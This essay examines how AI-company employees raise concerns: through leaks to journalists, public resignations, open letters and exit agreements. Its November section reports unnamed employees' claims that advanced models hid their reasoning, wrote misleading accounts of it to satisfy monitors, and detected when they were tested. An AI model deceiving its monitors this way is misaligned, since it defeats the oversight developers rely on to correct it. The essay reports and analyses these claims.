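Often the employee makes the first move. Platformer ended its article about Microsoft's ethics team by asking readers for tips and giving two email addresses. Kelsey Piper's story about OpenAI's exit agreements began instead with a rumour. She had covered the company for Vox since 2018 and had heard years earlier that it made departing staff promise not to criticise it. When she looked into the rumour, she learned that people who refused stood to lose their vested equity, as she told McKenzie in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. Reporters who cover one subject for years have an advantage, because a nervous source is more likely to write to someone whose work she knows.

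Suppose Dana writes to a reporter about the wrong drug doses. The reporter has to confirm that she works where she says and that she could know what she claims. The Associated Press, whose rules are quoted by the teaching site News Literacy Matters, accepts an anonymous source only if the source is reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge". Dana has direct knowledge of the doses because she ran the tests herself. She may not have direct knowledge of why an executive launched the chatbot anyway, if she heard the reasons from a colleague.

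The two of them also need to agree on what he may publish and how he will describe her, preferably before she tells him much. News organisations usually withhold an anonymous source's name from readers, but not from everyone in the newsroom. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, requires its editors to know who an unnamed source is. Poynter (2016) reported that The New York Times adopted a similar rule that year, after its public editor had repeatedly criticised its anonymous sourcing. Dana would therefore be trusting at least two people with her name. According to Ashford-Grooms (2025), NPR sometimes identifies a source by a first name or an initial, but never by a pseudonym, because a pseudonym is made up. Dana's team has only six people, so even an initial could identify her.

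The Associated Press lets anonymous sources supply information but not opinion or speculation. Under that rule, the reporter could publish the doses and the fact that a reviewer wrote "not ready" in her assessment, but not Dana's anonymous opinion that her bosses are reckless.

With a document or a recording, a journalist doesn't have to rely on a source's memory. Piper reviewed emails between OpenAI's human resources staff and people who were leaving. The company often suggested talking by phone instead. Some employees insisted on written answers, which gave them a clear record of the pressure and later helped to expose the practice.

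Next the reporter looks for independent confirmation. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells its journalists to talk to all sides of a dispute and to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Simon Willison, a programmer and former Guardian employee, explains in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (2023) that ideally the sources don't know each other. That is hard to arrange at an AI company, where the people who can confirm a safety dispute probably sat in the same meetings and have discussed it since.

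Reporters then give the company a chance to reply. Piper says some of them "hide the ball" by writing only that they have some reporting and would like to talk. She told OpenAI exactly what she had learned and asked to see the agreement, but OpenAI did not respond. She thinks that five years earlier she would probably have received at least an off-the-record comment. She also thinks the company would have been better off correcting the policy before her story came out.

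McKenzie, who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe, says that in the past, when a local newspaper called a bank about a wrongful foreclosure, the bank would ask for a week or two and cancel the foreclosure before the article appeared. Reporters now find it harder to wait, because a competitor may have the same story or the source may decide to go public alone. In Dana's case, a delay would be worthwhile if the company used it to fix the doses, but the company could also use the time to look for her. Asking the company a precise question creates a similar problem, because it gives the company a fair chance to correct a mistake but also reveals what has leaked.

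For the same reason, a reporter has to decide what to leave out. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that if only one employee has raised a particular grievance and it then appears in the press, the organisation gets a strong hint about the source. The exact wording of one of Dana's test questions might be enough to identify her. Paraphrasing it would protect her, but readers couldn't try the question themselves. SemiAnalysis removed the links to internal pages from Google's "no moat" memo and published everything else, which was reasonable if many people at Google had already read the memo.

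Some mistakes still get published. Platformer first wrote that Microsoft's ethics staff learned of their dismissal on a Zoom call, then corrected this to a Teams call. Willison considers detailed retractions a sign that a publication cares about its standards.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Readers can often tell from a reporter's wording how the reporter knows something. Willison shows this with a November 2023 New York Times article about quarrels on OpenAI's board, in which neighbouring sentences rest on very different evidence.

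A recording is usually the strongest evidence of what someone said. After Platformer published quotations from the audio of John Montgomery's meeting, Microsoft could hardly claim that a disgruntled employee had invented them. But the audio proves only that he gave speed as the reason, not that it was the real one, and readers had to trust Platformer's choice of passages. AI can now imitate voices, so a reporter also needs to know where a recording came from.

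Documents are nearly as good. The Times reported that Sam Altman had complained to colleagues about a research paper that he thought criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised Anthropic's, citing an email from him that its reporters had viewed. Willison infers that they probably didn't look for a second source, and they hardly needed one to establish what Altman wrote. A document's contents may still be untrue, however. The internal documents about Amazon's Q show that employees were worried about leaks, but they don't prove that Q leaked anything.

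Several witnesses can make a strong case if they saw the event themselves. Three people who had been on a video call told the Times how OpenAI executives confronted the board hours after it fired Altman. Attribution to "people familiar with" a matter is common but weaker. Willison takes the phrase to mean that the sources were in a position to hear what happened from someone directly involved, so two of them could be repeating the same colleague. The Times relied on two people familiar with the process for its claim that Jen Gennai had edited the Bard review.

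Readers rely most on editors' judgement when a story has a single source. The Times reported that senior OpenAI leaders had discussed removing Helen Toner from the board, and attributed this to one "person involved in the conversations". Reuters' rules allow a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases. Reuters' own report on Q* relied on one person for the link between that project and the letter to the board, though it followed another of the rules by stating what its reporters couldn't confirm.

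Even a reply from a named source needs careful reading. Three people told the Times that the founders of Anthropic had tried to push Altman out of OpenAI before they left. An Anthropic spokeswoman answered that the founders had negotiated their exit on mutually agreeable terms. Willison counts this as partial confirmation. That seems generous, because the spokeswoman confirmed negotiations but said nothing about an attempt to remove anyone.

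### What newsletters and specialist outlets add

Casey Newton, formerly the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, founded Platformer in 2020. It normally comes out three times a week and has more than 200,000 readers. Newton writes in *About Platformer* that they include executives at Google, Amazon and Apple. Another reporter's newsletter, Sources, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its subscribers' employers. Such readers are useful because some can act on a story and others can supply the next one.

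Paying readers also give a newsletter some independence. Platformer's *Ethics policy* allows ads only in the free weekly edition and bars companies the newsletter covers from buying them, so Microsoft couldn't punish an unwelcome story by cancelling its ads. But people who work in technology will pay for news about reorganisations and executives' quarrels, and a writer who depends on their subscriptions may give less attention to a dangerous flaw that is dull to read about.

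Newsletters can publish quickly. Platformer ran the Microsoft story a week after the layoffs and the Amazon story three days after the launch of Q. Its staff is very small, and only two writers signed one edition in April 2026 (Newton and Markianos, 2026, in *Following*). A newsroom of that size would struggle to interview 15 or 18 people for one article, as the Times and Bloomberg did for their accounts of Bard.

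Other specialist outlets serve narrower audiences. The Information sells subscriptions to people who follow the technology business closely, and its reporters broke the news that Meta was splitting up its Responsible AI team. SemiAnalysis writes about chips and AI for technical readers and investors, so it could print an engineer's whole argument about cheap model training, which a general newspaper would probably have cut to a few paragraphs. Transformer covers AI policy and reported in detail on who receives complaints at OpenAI, a subject too narrow for most front pages. It depends on philanthropic money, some of it from funders who worry about AI risk. The section of Vox that hired Piper also started with a grant, which she says allowed it to write about AI in 2018, when few readers were interested.

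Some former employees now write newsletters. Miles Brundage announced his departure from OpenAI in his, and Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, writes one called Clear-Eyed AI. They can explain what a test measures and notice what a company's announcement omits. But they usually have no editor to challenge them, and confidentiality agreements may still prevent them from writing about the most valuable things they know.

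Commentators use this reporting to put pressure on companies. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that investigative journalists and outspoken staff matter more as AI develops faster, because governments may not have time to pass laws. He thinks companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing employees. His commentary on OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 relied on The Wall Street Journal's report that a leak inquiry had led to the dismissals.

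### How the Microsoft story travelled

The Verge also published Platformer's article of 13 March 2023, under the names of its original reporters, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton. Newton was still a contributing editor at The Verge. This brought the story to many people who didn't subscribe to Platformer, but it wasn't independent confirmation, because both versions came from the same investigation.

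The next day Meyer wrote about it in Fortune's technology newsletter and credited Platformer. He added an interview with Joanna Bryson, the ethics professor, and a new statement in which Microsoft said its growing investment had "at times" meant adjusting team structures. He also linked the cuts to Meta's announcement of 10,000 more layoffs. But he didn't mention that the team had shrunk to about seven people before Microsoft closed it, so a reader could easily have thought a whole department lost its jobs that week.

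Mackie's (2023) trade-press report, *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, kept the numbers and placed the closure among other cuts at the company, including its AltspaceVR team. But Mackie blurred the order of events by writing that Microsoft had eliminated the team largely because of pressure from its two top executives. Montgomery had given that explanation in October for the transfers, when he said the team would survive. Mackie also repeated the account of the Zoom call, perhaps because he had read Platformer's article before the correction.

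Meyer and Mackie both repeated the account of pressure from senior management but left out the memo about Bing Image Creator. The memo's warning that users could copy a living artist's style with a short description was the only claim in the original story that readers could have tested.

### Criticisms of this kind of reporting

Companies often suspect that a source has a grievance, and sometimes they are right. Piper says a reporter always has to consider whether a former employee is simply disgruntled. Media Helping Media's training guide *Handling story leaks and tip-offs* calls the leaker's motives a critical factor. Motive matters most when a story depends on somebody's word, since an angry employee can still hand over a genuine recording. People with no complaints about their employer seldom risk calling a reporter.

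Companies can also leak for their own benefit. A rumour about a powerful unreleased model may attract investors or talented staff, even if it sounds alarming. Nobody has shown that OpenAI planted the Q* story, but a reporter who hears of a frightening breakthrough should still ask who benefits from its publication. McKenzie describes an older arrangement in which companies gave reporters news and access, and reporters were open to covering their products in return. Depending on such access gives a reporter a reason to go easy on a company, but losing it makes facts harder to check.

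Paywalls can keep a report from the people it concerns. Drew's article in The Information about OpenAI's whistleblower policy is for subscribers, and most of the employees the policy covers probably don't subscribe. Publications that depend on subscriptions have to charge readers, and free outlets usually repeat the main news within hours, but the quality of these copies varies. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* gave the basic facts for free and said it was unclear what the men had leaked. It then suggested, without new evidence, that one dismissal might reflect bad feeling between Altman and Ilya Sutskever.

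Many reporters lack the time or training to check a technical claim. Piper blames the decline of advertising income, which leaves some of them with story quotas and little chance to become experts. Checking can be hard, as in a recent dispute over OpenAI's new model, Astra. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". OpenAI then opened a leak investigation, which suggests it believed something confidential had got out but doesn't show that The Information had understood it correctly. Outsiders couldn't look inside the model to find out.

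Piper has also criticised The New York Times. Former employees told her that its technology reporters had instructions to look for wrongdoing, which she thought went beyond normal editorial direction. Other journalists at the paper told her they had felt no such pressure. Her evidence has the same weakness as many stories about AI companies, because it comes from unnamed former employees.

Publishers also do business with the companies their reporters investigate. In late May 2024 Vox Media, which then owned Vox and The Verge, announced a deal allowing OpenAI to use its journalism, less than two weeks after Vox had published Piper's story about OpenAI's exit agreements. The Associated Press and News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, have also signed agreements with OpenAI. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023 for using its articles without permission.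 Editors could be gentler on a company that has a deal with their publisher, or harsher on one their publisher is suing.

Critical stories still appear. Vox published Piper's while its owner was presumably negotiating, and the Journal was the first to report OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). These examples are somewhat reassuring, but the public can't know how many stories editors have dropped.

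Personal ties are easier to disclose. Newton's fiancé has worked as a software engineer at Anthropic since January 2025. Newton says his fiancé won't be a source or tell him company secrets, and he links to a disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. He owns no shares in individual companies but holds stock options in Vox Media. Disclosure lets readers take these interests into account when he criticises OpenAI, but his household may still benefit if Anthropic does well.

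### How companies look for a source

An employer has a large advantage in finding a source because it controls the work laptops, the chat system and the file server. Access logs record who opened a document and when. If forty people opened the final version of Dana's review but only three opened the draft that the reporter quoted, the company can narrow its search to those three. The Information has reported that OpenAI's security staff give published articles to a special version of ChatGPT, which searches internal messages and documents for matching details. According to Futurism, OpenAI had advertised by January 2024 for an "insider risk investigator" whose duties included analysing unusual activity.

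Investigators may be able to learn something from a message without reading it, because phone records show who contacted whom and when (The Intercept, 2025). This information is called metadata. US government investigators sought these records for reporters at CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post, including records for their personal numbers. A private company can't simply order a phone carrier to hand over records, but it can examine its own network and ask employees to show it their devices.

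In September 2026, OpenAI was conducting an inquiry after The Information published an article about Astra. The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later and says that using Signal was not the only reason. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

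Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, so outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry found the right people. Two of the researchers said OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them, but one of the two, Tomek Korbak, called such messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

Signal encrypts messages so that only the participants can read them, but encryption doesn't protect them from someone who unlocks a participant's phone. Owen interviewed eight journalists for *How to leak to a journalist* and warned that no method of leaking is completely secure.

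### What shield laws protect

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right to refuse to name a source or hand over unpublished material to a court. A shield law is a statute that grants this right. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court found no constitutional right for reporters to withhold such evidence from a grand jury, and Congress has never passed a general shield law. Most states offer some protection through statutes or court decisions, but its strength varies.

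California's shield law prevents courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to identify a source. It is especially important because many AI companies are based in the state. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two news websites. A California appeals court decided that the websites' publishers had the same protection as traditional journalists. Someone who runs an AI newsletter would have a good argument for similar treatment, although someone who merely posts a stolen file on a chat server might not.

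European courts have also protected reporters from companies looking for a source. In *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a British court had violated a trainee journalist's freedom of expression by ordering him to reveal who had told him about a company's financial troubles.

These rules would protect Dana less than she might expect. If her employer sued and demanded her name, the reporter could resist, but a shield law would not stop the company from checking its access logs and firing her. James Risen of The New York Times spent seven years fighting an order to testify about a source and, as ProPublica notes, never had to name the source. Prosecutors still convicted a former CIA officer, Jeffrey Sterling, largely with records of his calls and emails with Risen.

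### Organisations that support sources

Because a reporter can promise so little, some nonprofits help employees before, during and after publication. The Signals Network gives whistleblowers independent legal advice and psychological support. In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, Perrigo describes working with it on a story about Facebook's content moderators in Africa, for which it supported his source, Daniel Motaung. It gave similar help to Frances Haugen, who passed thousands of Facebook documents to The Wall Street Journal. In other cases it has provided temporary safe houses and secure communications technology. Perrigo says that becoming a public whistleblower is lonely and isolating, and that the organisation's personal support was crucial.

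This arrangement also helps reporters. If a newspaper paid for Dana's lawyer, her employer could accuse it of buying her story. A separate organisation can advise her in her own interest, including telling her not to publish. Reporters have also tried to set their own standards. Nieman Lab (2019) describes the Perugia Principles, guidelines for journalists who work with whistleblowers, which Julie Posetti, Suelette Dreyfus and Naomi Colvin wrote for the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech.

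Psst.org helps employees avoid speaking out alone. An employee can leave information in its encrypted "digital safe", and its lawyers look for others who have reported something similar. If two of Dana's colleagues had separately left their own concerns about the chatbot there, the three accounts could be made public together, and the company would find it harder to single her out. This works only if others come forward too, which is unlikely when few people know about a fault.

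The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies, also helps employees who aren't sure whether they have anything to report. Through its Third Opinion service, they can ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. Dana could ask how dangerous a certain kind of dosing error would be without naming the chatbot or her employer. With so little information, an expert couldn't tell her whether the product is safe to launch, but he might tell her that the error is trivial, or that she should see a lawyer before she does anything else.

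## Resigning in public and signing joint letters

Some employees speak publicly under their own names. If Dana resigned and wrote that she no longer trusted how her company decided to launch products, readers would have only her judgement to go on, and they would weigh it by her job, her experience and what she had given up to say it. Readers could study the wrong doses without knowing anything about her if she leaked her test results instead.

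Many people who speak this way have already left the company or announce their departure at the same time. They no longer have a job to lose, but they usually still owe their former employer confidentiality, so Dana would probably leave out the doses.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He had joined in 2013, when Google bought his company for $44 million. According to Fortune (2023), he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, and found it hard to see how anyone could stop them.

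DW quotes his statement on Twitter that Google had "acted very responsibly" and that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him telling MIT Technology Review, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He added that his praise for Google would also be more credible once he had left. He was probably right, since readers have good reason to discount an employee's praise for his employer.

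A few weeks earlier, The New York Times had reported that two Google reviewers wanted to hold back Bard. Hinton's good opinion of Google doesn't refute that report, because he led a research team in Toronto and may not have known what happened to a product review in another part of the company.

Hinton made public that he, one of the field's founders, had come to fear the technology, but he revealed no secret product or test result. His change of mind is useful evidence for people who can't assess the technical arguments themselves, though it bears only on the very general question of how dangerous AI is, and eminent researchers disagree about that. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, thought such fears were exaggerated.

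### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Seven of the thirteen signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. The four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

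The signers wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which companies and legislators have since adopted only in part.

| What the signers asked of companies | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI had promised shortly before the letter not to enforce its non-disparagement terms |
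| Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
| Support open criticism, including to the public, as long as it protects trade secrets | OpenAI tells staff they may go to outside authorities without informing the company first |
| Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | OpenAI still lists leaks to the media as misconduct |

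The fourth demand was the most ambitious, but the signers limited it. They accepted that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. A company could still object that an employee might decide too quickly that the process had failed. But without some such protection, an employee has no safe way to tell the public after everyone in authority has rejected their warning.

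OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* describes OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee as an attempt to address concerns on the company's own terms. The signers wanted an independent organisation, but the committee was part of OpenAI's board.

Legislators were more receptive to the general idea. A year later Bommasani and colleagues told California's governor that whistleblower protections were a key way to make AI companies more transparent. It's hard to tell how much of this interest came from the letter.

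The signers described no particular incident in the letter, and Kokotajlo made his claim about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 separately, to The New York Times. But the letter showed that some OpenAI employees were afraid to criticise the company under their own names.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that several experts at AI companies were quitting in protest or voicing grave concerns. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) likewise treated that week's departures from OpenAI and Anthropic as warnings about risk. The two best-known statements addressed quite different subjects.

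Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in a New York Times essay that people had told the chatbot very private things, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit them. The public already knew about the advertisements. Hitzig added an insider's view of where they could lead, which readers could judge without internal documents.

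Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced on 9 February that he was leaving. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had seen how hard it was for people to act on their values. But he named no decision he thought Anthropic had got wrong, so the public learned little about the company from his letter.

### A letter the executives signed

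In July 2026, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

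The letter had 1,171 signatures on 29 July and soon passed 1,200. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

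The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some headlines suggested they did. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi thinks so many people signed partly for this reason and partly because the letter did not spell out the worst dangers. Employees could support the request without agreeing about how likely a catastrophe was. In their published comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people had to slow down to survive, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

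The signers of the 2024 letter were challenging their employers, whereas an Anthropic employee who signed in 2026 was agreeing with the chief executive. That took much less courage, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would oppose a decision by their own company. It is also unclear what share of all employees signed.

The letter contained no new test results or incidents. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued it for creating "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Many researchers had probably worried in private, but now they and legislators could see that senior people at competing companies were willing to voice the same worries.

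### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His main post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

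The Anthropic researcher who quit thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies shouldn't make decisions this important alone. He did not call the work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. This fits with his charge of irresponsibility if he meant, as his other remarks suggest, that building such systems at this speed is reckless in itself. But readers who took his resignation as evidence of a cover-up at Anthropic were mistaken.

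Coxon's one claim about things outsiders couldn't see was that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), soon said much the same in public. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

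The 10 percent figure, which got a lot of attention, is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His remark about the plan is more informative because he is one of the people who would have to write that plan. He also made the remark while still working at Anthropic, which suggests that the company tolerates more public criticism than many employers would.

### Staff organise

Coxon's colleagues were not especially surprised. In messages that The New York Times viewed, an Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public" (Isaac and Conger, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). People who join a chat about AI safety are probably more worried than the average employee, so the messages don't show what most of Anthropic's staff thought. Six people told the newspaper that some workers at AI companies were urging executives to pause development until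 proper safeguards were in place.

Other researchers also spoke under their own names. The Irish Times, which carried a longer version of the article, quotes Julie Steele of OpenAI, who thought AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who feared that AI would kill everyone. That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants stronger safeguards and helps workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people wondering whether to leave also consider how to use their leverage by staying.

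A group of employees can do things that one person resigning can't. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that US labour law already protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. A company couldn't legally fire them for planning demands or striking over those conditions. Many safety demands would arguably qualify, such as better whistleblower protection or more staff for a safety team. Employees who struck over a danger unrelated to their work would lose this protection, but skilled AI researchers are so hard to replace that a company might negotiate anyway.

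Suppose OpenAI's managers wanted to build a model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said that Anthropic would build one first if OpenAI didn't. Organised staff at each company could promise to strike if their own employer went ahead, so neither company could use the other as an excuse. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such a deal might be only borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

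The plan also depends on researchers being willing to lose money or a job. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed doesn't show whether they are. The Coalition is also very new and has yet to show that it can change a company's decision.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, a safety worker leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken" and wanted AI developers to be as careful as operators of nuclear power plants. He argued that safety controls failed repeatedly across the industry.

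By then the public already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found other incidents that they said OpenAI had kept quiet. Robinson added the claim that the company's culture was to blame for such failures, which a company might prefer to treat as separate technical faults. Robinson spent years there and is well placed to make that judgement, but it is one person's view of a large organisation.

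OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. These steps don't show whether the company's culture is sound, since a company with good habits might have noticed the problem earlier.

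Later that month the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers gave other employees a new reason to be careful about what they said.

### The unnamed employees of November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies, told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

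Mills' sources gave more detail than most of the people who had signed their names. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Developers often check a model by reading the steps it writes before it answers, so a false account could defeat one of their main safeguards.

Coxon had already said in September that models detect when researchers are testing them, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) mentions a similar warning that month from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. The claims about false reasoning in unreleased models were more specific, but nobody outside the companies could test them. Mills also doesn't say how often the false reasoning occurred or how many of her sources had seen it themselves.

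OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither company, in the replies she quotes, denies that the models behaved this way. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If they testified, legislators could ask them what they had seen themselves and what they had only heard from colleagues.

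### Are these statements vague, or good for business?

Critics have complained about such warnings since at least May 2023, when Hinton, Sam Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports the linguist Emily Bender's reply that people should worry about the real harms companies were already causing, "not abt Skynet". Other critics said that AI developers' dire warnings advertised the power of their products and distracted from regulation. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement, answered in Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* that society could deal with present harms and prepare for later ones at the same time. This is a fair answer to the complaint about distraction, but it doesn't address the one about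 advertising.

That complaint is strongest against executives. When they say their companies may be close to automating AI research, they are warning the public but also describing something investors would pay for. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public.

This argument is much weaker against people who leave. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. The November report is also an odd advertisement, because a company can't earn much from a model its own staff think is too dangerous to release.

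Employees criticized for vagueness have good reason to be vague in some of their statements. They can lawfully describe a product that anyone can use, as Shane Jones did with Microsoft's image generator, but the most worrying evidence often concerns models that only insiders have seen. A researcher who published the results of an internal test could be sued, and might also help someone misuse the model.

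However, a departing employee can usually say whether she saw a specific failure or is worried about the future, and whether she raised the concern internally, without revealing confidential information. Coxon answered the first question when Mills interviewed him, which made his warning easier to assess. Sharma's letter would have been more useful if he had done the same.

When someone says she can't give details, readers can't tell whether she is holding back strong evidence or has none. The independent organisation that the Right to Warn signers proposed would help, because its experts could examine the confidential evidence and tell the public whether it supported the warning.

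## Confidentiality terms and dismissals

Departing employees are often vague because of contracts they signed. New employees at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after they leave. Companies have good reason to want one, since a competitor could save months of work by learning how they train a model. But these agreements tend to be broad. If Dana's agreement covers everything her company hasn't published about the chatbot, it covers the wrong drug doses as well as the source code.

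A non-disparagement clause restricts opinions as well as facts. Employers often put one in the separation agreement an employee signs when she leaves. She usually also signs a release, which gives up her right to sue over anything that happened while she worked there. To make these promises binding, the company generally has to offer her something it doesn't already owe her, such as a few months' pay. If she turns down the offer, she remains free to criticise the company.

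That choice is much harder if the company can also take away what she has already earned. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or share-like units, which typically vest over four years. Ordinarily, an employee who quits loses the units that haven't vested and keeps the rest. But she can't sell units in a private company on a stock exchange. She has to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company lets investors buy from its staff. If its documents allow it, the company can pressure her by threatening to cancel her vested units or exclude her from the sale.

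### What a refusal could cost

Suppose Dana earns $180,000 a year and received 4,000 units when she joined, now worth $200 each. The units vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after three. By then 3,000 units have vested, worth $600,000, and she loses the other 1,000 whatever she signs.

If the company offers her three months' pay to sign and cannot cancel her vested units, refusing costs her $45,000. If it can cancel them, refusing could cost her $645,000, or about three and a half years' salary.

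The company's power to exclude Dana from a sale is harder to value. If the next tender offer lets former staff sell half their vested units, she could raise $300,000 before tax. If the company excludes her, she still owns all 3,000 units and has lost nothing on paper. But if the price then falls to $100, her units are worth $300,000, whereas selling half would have left her with $450,000 in cash and units. If the price doubled instead, the exclusion would leave her richer on paper, but she can't know that when she refuses. In the meantime, she can't use the units to pay rent or a lawyer.

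The company may never cancel anything. Dana has to decide whether to sign before she finds out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement for departing staff had a non-disparagement clause with no end date. People who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, which helps explain why the terms stayed secret for years. Even after signing, they could lose all their vested equity if they broke the terms.

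Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the terms. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he had given up his equity to be able to criticise the company in future. The New York Times later put the equity's value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he hadn't signed, he was one of the few people who could discuss the terms without breaking them.

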